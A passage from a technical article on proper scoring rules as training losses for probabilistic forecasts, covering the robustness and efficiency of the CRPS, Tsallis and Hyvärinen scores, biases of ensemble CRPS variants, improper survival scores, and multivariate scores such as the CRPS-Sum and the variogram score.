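| CRPS | 1/10 | 3.46 |
| Scaled CRPS | 1/100 | 2.07 |
| Likelihood | 1/100 | 1.98 |

Squared error takes the plain average, so the noisy instrument makes the estimate much less precise. Likelihood divides each error by the variance of its instrument, which is the best possible weighting. The CRPS lies in between because its gradient depends on the error only through the number of standard deviations, which for small errors amounts to weighting by 1/σ. An average with those weights would have a variance of 3.31/n, and the CRPS adds the usual 5% to this because its gradient flattens for large errors. Nearly all of its loss of precision relative to likelihood comes from the weighting. To match the precision of likelihood, the CRPS needs 1.75 times as many observations and squared error needs 25 times as many.

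Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, study how the weighting described earlier for misspecified models affects the ranking of forecasts. They call a score locally scale invariant if a small error, measured relative to the spread of the true distribution, receives the same penalty at every scale. The log score has this property, but the CRPS penalty for such an error grows with σ, and the squared-error penalty grows with σ². In one example, a spatial model predicts each measuring station from all the others. Isolated stations are hard to predict and have wide forecast distributions, so they have the most influence on the average CRPS, even if most of the data come from densely covered areas.

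Their remedy is the scaled CRPS. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the distance to the outcome relative to the forecast's own spread. On its own it would favour extremely wide forecasts, and the logarithm prevents this. For a normal forecast, the gradient for the mean is that of the CRPS multiplied by a constant over s, which supplies the missing factor of 1/σ in the weights. In the two-instrument example this brings the variance to within 5% of the likelihood figure. One can compute the score from a set of sampled forecasts, without a density.

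Whether scale invariance is desirable depends on the purpose. Bolin and Wallin mention disease counts in counties of different sizes, where a scale-invariant score would give large populations less weight than they should have and make each person in a small county count for more. An electricity company might care about errors in megawatts and accept that its largest customers dominate. Both are reasons to give some errors more weight when the model is imperfect. If the model is right, weighting by scale only makes the estimates less precise.

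*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea to forecasts of extremes, such as heavy rainfall at many locations. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such purpose-built scores have been useful for evaluating forecasts, but few people have used them to fit models.

### How far one outlier can move the fit

Adding one observation y to a sample of n changes the estimate by roughly −g(y, θ*)/(nK). Multiplying this change by n gives the influence function, −g(y, θ*)/K. If the influence function stays bounded as y becomes more extreme, a single outlier can move the estimate only a limited amount.

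For the mean of a normal forecast, the influence under likelihood is the error y − m, which is unbounded. Under the CRPS it is σ√π (2Φ(z) − 1), which stays within ±1.77σ. The contrast is stronger for the standard deviation, where the influence is σ(z² − 1)/2 under likelihood but lies between −0.83σ and 2σ under the CRPS. With 500 observations, one outlier ten standard deviations from the mean shifts the likelihood estimates of the mean by 0.02σ and the standard deviation by about 0.1σ. Under the CRPS, the shifts are 0.0035σ and 0.004σ.

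Bolin and Wallin, who consider average scores as a way to rank models, nevertheless list the CRPS among scores that are not robust. The CRPS of a single forecast keeps growing as the outcome moves away from the forecast, so one outlier can change which of two models ranks higher even though it has little effect on the fit of either.

Extreme covariates can also distort a regression fitted by CRPS, even though the influence of y is bounded. If the forecast mean is βx, the chain rule multiplies the CRPS gradient by x, so one observation with a huge x can move β a long way.

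### The Tsallis score

Some scores limit the effect of outliers more strictly. The best known is the Tsallis score, also called the density power score:

Tsallis score = (γ − 1) ∫ f(x)^γ dx − γ f(y)^(γ−1), with γ > 1.

The gradient of the Tsallis score is the log-likelihood gradient multiplied by f(y)^(γ−1), apart from a term that keeps the estimating equation unbiased. Each observation is therefore weighted by a power of the density the model gives it. With γ = 1.25 and a normal model, an outcome three standard deviations from the mean has about a third of the weight of one at the mean, and an outcome five standard deviations away has 4%. As γ approaches 1, the weights become equal and the fit approaches maximum likelihood. Ruli, Ventura and Musio (2021), in *Robust confidence distributions from proper scoring rules*, report that in normal regression an observation's influence is bounded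 in y for every γ above 1.

The table compares the scores for a normal model. The last column gives the effect of an extremely distant outlier on the estimated standard deviation, in multiples of σ/n.

| Fit | Efficiency, mean | Efficiency, standard deviation | Effect of a distant outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.95 | 0.94 | no limit |
| CRPS | 0.95 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
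| Tsallis, γ = 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Tsallis, γ = 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Tsallis, γ = 2 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The scaled CRPS gains efficiency for the standard deviation but loses bounded influence, because its gradient in s grows in proportion to the error. This is still slower than under likelihood, where the gradient grows with the square of the error. The Tsallis score with γ = 1.25 looks better than the CRPS on these figures. It is about as efficient for the mean, more efficient for the standard deviation and much less sensitive to distant outliers. But an error of three standard deviations affects it slightly more than the CRPS (2.4 against 2.0), and it needs the forecast's density, which a set of samples does not provide. Larger values of γ make the estimates much less precise. *Decomposable Pseudodistances and Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2011) finds the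 same trade-off in a related family of robust estimates, where the efficiency for the standard deviation drops as low as 0.43.

Dawid and colleagues tested the Tsallis score on data in which 95% of the observations came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 5% from one with standard deviation 10. They counted how often 95% confidence regions for the mean and standard deviation contained the values 0 and 1. With 30 observations, the likelihood regions contained them 94% of the time without contamination and 36% of the time with it. The Tsallis regions with γ = 1.5 and the full correction contained them 94% of the time in both cases. On contaminated data, the coverage of the likelihood regions fell from 65% with 10 observations to 36% with 30, because more data brings the estimate closer to the wider distribution that describes all the observations.

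### When the outlier is real

In this test, likelihood fails if it does not recover the standard deviation of the main group. That criterion is right if the other 5% come from typing errors or broken sensors. If they come from storms or market crashes, future outcomes will include them, and the forecast should allow for them. In Dawid and colleagues' contaminated data, about one outcome in 32 lies beyond ±5, but a forecaster who recovered the main group perfectly would give such an outcome a probability of less than one in a million.

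Outliers alone don't show whether they are errors or real values, and a robust score treats both the same way, so we think it is a poor substitute for finding out where they came from. If they are errors, it is safer to remove or correct them where possible and use a robust score to protect against the ones that remain. If they are real, a model with heavier tails is a better remedy. Dawid and colleagues point out that bounded influence depends on both the score and the model, and a heavy-tailed model can bound it under ordinary likelihood. With a Student t distribution, for example, the likelihood gradient for the centre shrinks back towards zero as an observation moves very far from the centre. Such a model gives extreme values less weight when estimating the centre, but still gives them a realistic probability in the forecast.

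### Likelihood as a route to another objective

The small advantage of likelihood on the CRPS in a correct normal model is an instance of a general result. Hansen and Dumitrescu (2020), in *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?*, compare two ways to fit a model for a given criterion. The first optimises the criterion directly on the training data. The second fits a full distribution by maximum likelihood, then derives the forecast that would be best under the criterion if the fitted distribution were true. They prove that with a correct model the likelihood method has the lower expected loss in large samples, and that no other estimate of the same general kind does better. This holds even though the likelihood differs from the criterion, because a more precise estimate of the right value is better under any smooth criterion.

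Their main example is LinEx loss, an asymmetric penalty for forecasts that consist of a single number. For an error e, the outcome minus the forecast, it is

[exp(ce) − ce − 1] / c².

As c approaches 0, this loss becomes half the squared error. With c = 2, the loss from an outcome one unit above the forecast is almost four times the loss from an outcome one unit below, so the best forecast is above the mean. If outcomes are normal with mean μ and variance σ², the best forecast is μ + cσ²/2. The likelihood route estimates μ and σ² and puts them in this formula. The direct route averages exp(cy) over the data, takes the logarithm and divides by c.

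Hansen and Dumitrescu calculated the extra loss from estimation error when outcomes are standard normal. The table gives the likelihood route's extra loss as a fraction of the direct route's.

| c | Large-sample limit | n = 1,000 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

When asymmetry is strong, the direct route does badly because a few of the largest observations dominate the average of exp(cy). Fitting the normal model avoids this because it uses the whole sample to estimate how often large values occur. For the CRPS with a normal forecast, the corresponding fraction is 0.92, so using likelihood instead gains much less.

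If the model is wrong, the formula μ + cσ²/2 no longer gives the best forecast, and the likelihood route converges to the wrong value. For any fixed degree of misspecification, the direct route therefore has the smaller loss once the sample is large enough. To study smaller departures, Hansen and Dumitrescu drew outcomes from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution that gets closer to the normal as the sample grows. A number d controls how far from the normal it remains. With 200 observations and c = 2, the likelihood route's extra loss was about half the direct route's at d = 0. It was 7% larger at d = 1 and six times as large at d = 2.

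Testing the model before choosing a method is unreliable, because a sample can pass a normality test and still be far enough from normal to make likelihood the worse choice. They tried the Jarque-Bera test, which compares a sample's skewness and tail weight with those of a normal distribution. At d = 1.5, again with 200 observations and c = 2, the test detected the departure from normality only 48% of the time, although the likelihood route had 2.5 times the extra loss.

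They also forecast stock market volatility, using daily averages from 2005 to 2017 of log volatility over 646 stocks that had been in the S&P 500. They fitted each model on the first eight years and evaluated it on the last five, for horizons of 1 to 22 trading days and values of c from 0 to 1.5. For the direct route, they fitted a separate regression for each horizon under the loss in question. For the likelihood route, they fitted one model for the next day with normal errors, ran it forward to the required horizon, and added the adjustment for asymmetry.

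With the best model, which used averages over the past day, week and month, the direct route tended to do better as the horizon grew. This suggests that small errors in the one-day model build up when it is run forward. But at c = 1.5 the likelihood route was significantly better at every horizon beyond one day, so the better route for the same misspecified model depended on the objective. With two cruder models, which used only the last three or five days, the direct route did better almost everywhere. These results come from a single split of one series, with the financial crisis in the training years and a calmer market afterwards, so the precise pattern may not hold for other data.

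Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, show that maximum likelihood can remain optimal in large samples even when the model is wrong, but for a different objective from a forecaster's. Their researcher wants to do well in the worst case over distributions near the model, with a penalty for those further away. The result holds under squared error in the parameter, with no other restriction on how the model might be wrong. They assume that the parameter has a true value of its own, such as the average effect of a treatment, which the data may not reveal if the model is wrong. A forecaster wants parameter values that score well, and can see directly from the training data which ones do.

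When forecasts are judged by the CRPS, a similar calculation shows roughly when fitting by likelihood stops being better than fitting by the CRPS. In a nearly correct normal model, the greater precision of likelihood lowers the expected CRPS by about 0.03σ/n. If its target for the standard deviation differs from the CRPS target by b, this raises the expected CRPS by about 0.14b²/σ. The two effects are equal when b is 0.46σ/√n, which is 2% of σ for 500 observations and 0.5% for 10,000. In the contaminated example the two targets were much further apart than this, so the reduction from greater precision would be trivial compared with the increase from the wrong target.

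## Computing a scoring rule as a training loss

To fit a model, an optimiser has to evaluate the score and its gradient for every training case, often thousands of times. How hard that is depends on what the model outputs. The log score is easy to compute from a density, and the CRPS from a set of samples. Some models supply neither a usable density nor samples, and need a different score.

### Closed forms for standard distributions

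When a model outputs the parameters of a standard distribution, the log score needs only the formula for the density. The CRPS is an integral, but for many distributions statisticians have solved it. The earlier examples used the solution for the normal distribution. The logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails, has an even simpler one. With centre m, scale s and z = (y − m)/s, it is

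CRPS = s [ z − 2 log F(z) − 1 ], where F(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, collect such formulas in an R package. It includes the Student t, Laplace, exponential, gamma, log-normal, beta, generalised extreme value and generalised Pareto distributions, and for counts the Poisson, binomial and negative binomial. It also includes truncated and censored versions of the normal, logistic and t. The package supplies exact gradients for the normal, logistic and t families. For the others, R's optimiser approximates the gradient by changing each parameter slightly.

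A closed form can still cause numerical problems. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, forecast rainfall with a generalised extreme value distribution, moving all the probability below zero to zero itself. The formula for its CRPS divides by the shape parameter, so it becomes unreliable when the shape is close to zero. For shapes near zero, Scheuerer computed the CRPS at two small shape values, one negative and one positive, and interpolated between them. Scheuerer chose the CRPS partly because rainfall is often exactly zero and otherwise continuous. The CRPS uses only cumulative probabilities, so the same definition covers dry and wet days.

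### Mixtures

A mixture of normal distributions also has a closed form. Write A(d, v) for the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean d and variance v, which is d(2Φ(d/√v) − 1) + 2√v φ(d/√v). If component i has weight wᵢ, mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, then

CRPS = Σ wᵢ A(y − mᵢ, sᵢ²) − ½ ΣΣ wᵢ wⱼ A(mᵢ − mⱼ, sᵢ² + sⱼ²).

This is the distance form of the CRPS written out, since the difference between independent draws from components i and j is normally distributed. Because of the double sum, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of components, whereas for the log score it grows linearly.

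The CRPS of a mixture distribution often has no closed form. In *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Lerch (2017) modelled wind speed as a mixture of a truncated normal and a log-normal distribution. They fitted this mixture by maximum likelihood because minimising the CRPS would have required numerical integration at every step of the optimisation. They also tried a faster method, fitting each component separately by CRPS and then choosing only the mixing weight. With the components fixed, the forecast's cumulative distribution function is linear in the weight and the CRPS is quadratic in it, so the best weight has a formula that needs only one round of integration.

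On new data, the likelihood fit had a lower average CRPS than the two-step fit, at 1.100 versus 1.111 on forecasts for the western United States and 0.731 versus 0.735 on Hungarian forecasts. Likelihood fitting could adjust all the parameters together, which apparently mattered more than using the evaluation score in training. For rainfall mixtures, Baran and Lerch abandoned joint fitting after the optimiser behaved erratically in early tests.

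### Quantiles

Some models output quantiles instead of a distribution, for example the values that they expect the outcome to stay below with probability 10%, 50% and 90%. The standard loss for a quantile forecast q at level τ is

quantile loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At the 90% level, the loss is 0.9 when the outcome is one unit above the forecast q and 0.1 when it is one unit below. The average loss is lowest when q is the true 90% quantile.

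Averaging this loss over all levels gives half the CRPS. To see why, take the part of the CRPS integral below the outcome, where the integrand is F(x)². This square is the integral of 2τ over levels τ from 0 to F(x). A level τ is below F(x) when x is above the τ-quantile, so if one swaps the order of integration, level τ contributes 2τ times the distance from its quantile up to y. That is twice its quantile loss. The same argument works above the outcome, with 1 − τ in place of τ, and the result is

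CRPS = 2 ∫ (quantile loss at level τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

A model that predicts quantiles at K evenly spaced levels can be trained to minimise twice their average pinball loss, which approximates the CRPS. For a standard normal forecast and the ten levels 5%, 15%, …, 95%, the approximation is 0.239 when the outcome is 0 (the exact value is 0.234) and 2.47 when the outcome is 3 (the exact value is 2.44).

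If a model outputs each quantile separately, the quantiles can be in the wrong order, with the 60% quantile below the 50% one. A model can avoid this by outputting the lowest quantile and then a series of positive gaps. Joining the quantiles with straight lines gives a complete cumulative distribution, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS has a closed form for such piecewise linear distributions. The CRPS can also be computed exactly when a model gives probabilities to a finite list of values, as a language model can do with number tokens, because the integral becomes a sum.

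### Densities without a normalising constant

A flexible way to model a density is to let a neural network output any function η(y) and make the density proportional to exp(η(y)). Dividing exp(η(y)) by c = ∫ exp(η(y)) dy makes the total probability 1. Because c changes with the network's parameters, the log score has to include log c. When many outcomes are forecast jointly, computing the integral at every training step is infeasible.

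The Hyvärinen score avoids the constant by using only derivatives with respect to the outcome. For a single outcome it is

Hyvärinen score = (log f)″(y) + ½ [(log f)′(y)]².

Since log f = η − log c and c does not depend on y, the first and second derivatives of log f equal those of η. The score is therefore η″(y) + ½ η′(y)², which can be computed from the network. For several outcomes, the sum of the second derivatives replaces η″(y), and the squared length of the gradient replaces η′(y)².

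This penalty is proper because its expected value equals, up to a constant that does not depend on f, half the average squared difference between the slopes of log f and log g, where g is the true density. That average is zero only if the slopes agree, which makes the two densities the same. Expanding the square gives three terms: the average of ½[(log f)′]², a constant that does not depend on f, and the cross term. The cross term is −∫ (log f)′ g′ dy, because g times the slope of log g is g′. Integration by parts turns it into ∫ (log f)″ g dy, provided that (log f)′ g vanishes at both ends. Adding this to the first term gives the expected Hyvärinen score. Fitting a model this way is called score matching, although "score" here refers to the slope of the log density.

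For a normal forecast, the Hyvärinen score is −1/s² + (y − m)²/(2s⁴). If m and s are the same for all observations, minimising it gives the sample mean and the sample variance, as maximum likelihood does. If s varies between cases, the score weights errors by 1/s⁴ when fitting the mean, whereas likelihood weights them by 1/s², so the score favours cases with small s more strongly. It also requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute for a neural network when there are many outcomes. Even so, minimising this score, known as score matching, has become important in machine learning, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit it with part of the recent progress in diffusion models, which generate images, audio and video.

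### Samplers without a density

Other models produce samples directly. A neural network g with parameters θ turns the covariates x and random noise N into a possible outcome g(x, N). Running it again with new noise gives another sample. The density of these samples usually has no formula unless the network is invertible, and even then evaluating it can require a lot of computation.

The usual way to estimate the density from the samples is to put a small bump on each sample and add up the bumps. Jordan and colleagues warn that when the outcome falls in the tails, the estimated log score can depend heavily on the chosen width of the bumps. Another option is to train a second network to distinguish real outcomes from generated ones, but this adversarial training is often unstable.

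Kernel scores are simpler because they need only averages over draws. They have the same form as the CRPS and the energy score, with a suitable measure of dissimilarity h(x, y) in place of the distance. With M independent samples x₁, …, x_M, an unbiased estimate of the score is

(1/M) Σ h(xᵢ, y) − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ h(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all i ≠ j.

To train the network, one holds the noise fixed, so that each sample is an ordinary function of the parameters θ, and differentiates this estimate with respect to θ. For the CRPS, the derivative of |xᵢ − y| is the derivative of xᵢ, with a plus sign if the sample lies above the outcome and a minus sign if it lies below. The first term pulls every sample towards the outcome, and the second pushes the samples apart. This method needs differentiable outputs. For forecasts written as text, developers can instead use the score as a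 reward in reinforcement learning.

### The plain ensemble CRPS and its bias

Weather forecasters call a set of samples an ensemble and each sample a member. The oldest way to score an ensemble treats it as a complete forecast distribution that gives each member probability 1/M:

plain CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2M²) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second sum now runs over all pairs, including i = j.

Computing the second term directly takes about M² operations, but sorting the members first is faster. The i-th smallest member is the larger in i − 1 pairs and the smaller in M − i pairs, so it enters the sum of distances with a weight of 2i − M − 1. With 1,000 members, this replaces about 500,000 distances with one sort and one pass through the list. The saving is small for the handful of members used in training neural networks, and running the network for each member takes far more computation.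 The shortcut also fails for the energy score, because vectors have no natural order. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, instead use a compiler to generate fast code for their scores.

The sorted formula also shows that the plain CRPS equals twice the average quantile loss when the sorted members are treated as the quantiles at levels 1/(2M), 3/(2M) and so on. This works well for a network with M fixed outputs. Two outputs, for example, would converge to the 25% and 75% quantiles, which summarise the distribution well. But if the members are independent draws, minimising the plain CRPS gives a forecast distribution that is too narrow.

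Suppose that outcomes are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the model draws M independent members from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The expected score has the same two terms as in the contaminated example, except that the plain CRPS also counts the zero distance from each member to itself, which multiplies the second term by 1 − 1/M:

√(2/π) · √(s² + σ²) − (1 − 1/M) · s/√π.

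Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives √2 · s/√(s² + σ²) = 1 − 1/M, and hence

s/σ = (M − 1)/√(M² + 2M − 1).

More training data does not help, because the bias depends only on the number of members.

The log score has the opposite bias, according to *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014). To compute it from an ensemble, one can insert the ensemble's mean and variance into the normal density. A small ensemble sometimes has a variance far below that of the distribution it came from. The log score then penalises a miss severely, so it favours members that are too spread out. Under the assumptions above, the best spread for M members is √((M − 1)/(M − 3)) times the true spread, and with two or three members the expected score is infinite whatever the spread.

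| Members | Best s/σ, plain CRPS | Best s/σ, log score of a fitted normal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | none |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

### The fair CRPS and its flaw

The fair CRPS corrects the bias by averaging only over pairs of different members:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

For independent members, its expected value equals the expected CRPS of the distribution they came from, so the best spread is s = σ for any ensemble size. This holds for members from any distribution with a finite mean, whereas the correction for the log score assumes that they are normal. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) points out that one can train with as few as two members. This greatly reduces computation for weather models, where every member requires a full run of a large network. Bonev, Kurth and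 colleagues (2025) used 16 members per forecast and 1,024 graphics processors in the first stage of training *FourCastNet 3*. They also added a second loss term, because a CRPS computed separately at each location does not depend on how the locations vary together.

A flaw of the fair CRPS is that, with two members, it is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. For an outcome of 18 degrees, members at 17 and 19 score zero, and so do members at −82 and 118. If both members are on the same side of the outcome, the score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member.

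Two independent members drawn from a very wide distribution still score badly on average, because about half the time both land on the same side of the outcome and the nearer one is usually far off. But when the two members bracket the outcome, the optimiser gets no information about how far apart they should be. Larger ensembles have a weaker form of this problem. If the highest member is above the outcome, the pull towards the outcome exactly cancels the push from the other members, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that member is zero.

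Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe the extreme case, in which all members but one equal the outcome and the last can take any value without changing the loss. Developers often train neural networks with 16-bit numbers to save time, and with so few digits exact ties are more likely. As a remedy, Lang and colleagues propose the almost fair CRPS, a weighted average of the two versions:

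almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × plain CRPS.

This is the same as multiplying the second term of the fair CRPS by 1 − ε, where ε = (1 − α)/M. With α set to 0.95, two members on either side of the outcome and a distance D apart have a loss of 0.0125D, so the loss falls slightly as they move closer together. The change also introduces a small bias. In the normal example, the best spread is 0.95 times the true spread with two members and 0.98 times with four.

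Low precision causes another problem, because the loss is a small difference between two larger sums, and rounding errors in the sums can swamp it. To avoid this, Lang and colleagues compute the loss pair by pair, as

1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ ( |xᵢ − y| + |xⱼ − y| − (1 − ε)|xᵢ − xⱼ| ), over all i ≠ j.

The distance between two members can never exceed the sum of their distances to the outcome, so no term in this sum is negative.

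### Members that depend on one another

The fair CRPS is fair only if the members are independent given the covariates. If a network could coordinate two members, it could put one far above any plausible outcome and the other far below, and the loss would always be zero.

Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows that much milder coordination is enough to cause harm. One example is a standard correction for weather ensembles, which multiplies each member's deviation from the ensemble mean by a constant c. This links the members, because they all affect the mean. Suppose that the original ensemble is already reliable, so that c should be 1, and that the predictable part of the weather varies much more than the ensemble's spread. By Roberts's formulas, minimising the expected fair CRPS then gives c = 2.45 with three members and c = 1.27 with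 nine. With two members, the loss keeps falling as c grows, so it has no minimum. Minimising the plain CRPS gives the correct value, c = 1, in this limit.

Neural networks that exchange information between members have the same weakness. Roberts found that their apparent improvements in fair CRPS can come from excessive spread. The proposed remedy is a network that corrects each member without using the others. It seems wise to check the spread of any such model with a larger ensemble than it was trained on, since a good fair CRPS in training may mislead.

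### Starting values and constraints

The CRPS of a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s is convex in m and s together, unlike the log score. It equals the average of |m + sZ − y| over a standard normal Z, minus s/√π. The first term is convex because it is an average of absolute values of linear functions, and the second is linear in s. If the model makes both m and s linear functions of the covariates, the average CRPS therefore has no false minima in which an optimiser could get stuck.

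The log score's gradients can be very large at a bad starting point. With an error of 10 and a standard deviation s of 0.1, the gradient is about 1,000 in magnitude for the mean and 100,000 for s, compared with 1 and 0.56 for the CRPS. A sensible starting value for s therefore matters more when fitting with the log score.

The loss is not convex for every model, so forecasters still choose starting points carefully. Scheuerer refitted the rainfall model every day on the previous 30 days of data, starting from the previous day's parameters. Stopping the optimiser after one step gave smoother parameters over time and slightly better forecasts than running it to convergence, because the later steps mostly fitted noise.

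The standard deviation must also stay positive. Jordan and colleagues modelled its logarithm in a rainfall example, and neural networks often use a function such as log(1 + exp(u)), which is positive for any output u. Both methods make s a curved function of the parameters, so the guarantee against false minima no longer applies. Baran and Lerch instead used an optimiser that accepts constraints on the coefficients of their rainfall models. Scheuerer's program returned a very high loss for forbidden values, although the optimiser never tried any.

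### Likelihoods without a minimum

Fitting a mixture of normals by likelihood can fail completely, because the log score may have no minimum. If one component is centred on a single observation and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the density at that observation grows without limit, while the other component still gives the remaining observations a reasonable density. Each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation lowers the total log score by about 2.3. The models with the lowest scores therefore assign a substantial probability to that one past value recurring.

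If a neural network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation s is flexible enough for its mean to pass exactly through one observation, it can make the logarithmic loss fall without limit by shrinking s toward zero there. The Hyvärinen score has the same problem and falls even faster because it contains −1/s².

The CRPS cannot fall below zero, so shrinking a component's standard deviation can reduce the loss by only a limited amount. To guard against such shrinkage when fitting by likelihood, modelers usually set a lower limit on each standard deviation or penalize small values.

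### Poor means from learning the variance too

Training on likelihood can also give a worse mean than training on squared error, even when the model can fit both the mean and the variance. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared error, the network fitted the mean as closely as the noise allowed within 100,000 updates, but with likelihood it still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million.

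The likelihood gradient for the mean is the error divided by s², where s is the predicted standard deviation. Early in training, the network fits some regions better than others, and it learns a large s where the fit is poor. This reduces the weight of those regions, so they improve even more slowly. Suppose typical errors are 0.01 in one region and 0.3 in another, and s has adjusted to match. The likelihood gradient is then 30 times larger in the region with small errors, while the squared-error gradient is 30 times larger in the region with large errors. The CRPS gradient depends only on the error divided by s, so it is the same in both.

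To reduce the effect, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each case's log score by s^(2β), treating this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary likelihood, and β = 1 gives the same gradient for the mean as squared error. They found that β = 0.5, which divides each error by s instead of s², generally worked best. The CRPS treats small errors the same way, so CRPS training should be less prone to the problem.

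Giving less weight to cases with a large s is right when they are noisy, as in the earlier example with two instruments, but wrong when the network has not learned them yet. We cannot tell these two situations apart from the loss alone. In one data set on the motion of objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the cases that likelihood training had neglected were the most important ones, because they involved physical interactions.

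### Losses for censored outcomes

A score that is easy to compute is of little use if it is not proper. Studies of survival times usually end while some patients are still alive, so researchers know only that those patients' survival times exceed a certain value. Statisticians call such outcomes censored. Several groups adapted proper scores to censored data, producing scores such as a survival version of the CRPS and an integrated Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel report that Rindt and colleagues later showed these scores to be improper.

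Minimizing the survival CRPS can produce a wrong forecast. This loss equals the ordinary CRPS for a patient who dies during the study, but for a patient still alive at the end it includes only the part of the integral up to that time. Suppose a study lasts five years and half the patients survive it. Beyond five years, only the patients who died contribute to the loss, and their contribution is smallest when the forecast probability of having died is 1. Predicting that all the survivors die as soon as the study ends therefore minimizes the loss.

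Rindt and colleagues proved that the standard likelihood for censored data is proper. This likelihood uses the density for observed deaths and the probability of surviving past the last known date for everyone else. Yanagisawa has since constructed proper versions of the Brier score and the ranked probability score for survival times.

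## What a scoring rule leaves undetermined

Several parameter values can give a proper score the same lowest expected value, and then no amount of data can determine which one to choose. A scoring rule identifies a parameter if moving that parameter away from its target value always raises the expected score, even after the other parameters are adjusted to compensate.

Sometimes the model itself leaves parameters undetermined. Swapping two components of a mixture changes the parameters but not the distribution, so no scoring rule can distinguish the two versions. This is harmless because the forecasts are identical. The ambiguity matters only when different distributions get the same expected score.

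The simplest case is squared error, which does not depend on the forecast standard deviation s and so leaves it undetermined. An optimiser leaves s at its starting value. The curvature K in the sandwich formula J/(nK²) is zero, so the formula gives no finite variance for the estimate of s.

A near failure is harder to notice. The expected score has a single minimum but rises so slowly around it that the estimate is useless at any realistic sample size. Steepness alone is a poor guide to this, because multiplying a score by 1,000 makes its surface 1,000 times steeper without changing the estimate. What counts is the curvature relative to the noise in the gradient. (A score can also be flat for a single outcome, as the fair CRPS is when two members bracket it, without being flat on average.)

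### Correlation between outcomes

Suppose a utility's model forecasts electricity demand in two cities, each as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a suitable scale, and has a parameter r for the correlation between them. If the training loss is the sum of the two cities' CRPSs, r has no effect on it, because each CRPS uses only the distribution for its own city. Yet the chance that total demand exceeds 4 is 0.2% when r = 0 and 2% when r = 0.9. The same problem occurs for any number of places or times, and for any other score computed separately for each outcome and then summed.

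The problem disappears if the model forecasts the outcomes in sequence and each forecast can use the earlier outcomes, since these forecasts together imply the joint distribution. A neural network trained on separate scores may also produce realistic joint forecasts, but the correlation then comes from its architecture rather than the loss.

An obvious remedy is the CRPS-Sum, which computes the CRPS of the sum of all the series. It has become popular for evaluating neural forecasting models, but it determines only the distribution of the sum. If two series always cancel, their sum is always zero, and a forecast that reproduces the cancellation gets a perfect score whatever variance it gives each series.

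Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, showed how serious this problem can be on real data. They compared GP-Copula, a leading neural model, with two dummy forecasts of daily exchange rates for eight countries. One dummy averages the latest values of all eight rates and forecasts that number, plus a tiny random error, for every currency. The other forecasts each currency's own latest value, again with a tiny random error.

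| Forecast | CRPS-Sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same forecast for all currencies | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Each currency's last value | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The first dummy forecasts individual currencies very badly, with a CRPS 48 times that of GP-Copula. But eight times the average is the sum, so it gets the total nearly right and has the better CRPS-Sum. The second dummy does better on all three scores, probably because the latest value is hard to beat when forecasting exchange rates, so its result is not evidence against the CRPS-Sum in particular.

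The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill introduced in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015), uses differences between outcomes instead of their total:

variogram score = Σ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p )², over all pairs i, j.

The weights wᵢⱼ are often all 1, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. Adding 5 degrees to the forecast for every town leaves all the differences unchanged, so the score cannot detect a shared bias. In the two-city example with a common standard deviation s, the difference has variance 2s²(1 − r). The score therefore depends on s and r only through s²(1 − r), and a forecast with s² = 1 and r = 0.5 gets the same score as one with s² = 0.5 and r = 0. Fitting a model with the variogram score requires combining it with a score that determines the separate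 distributions.

### How weak is the energy score?

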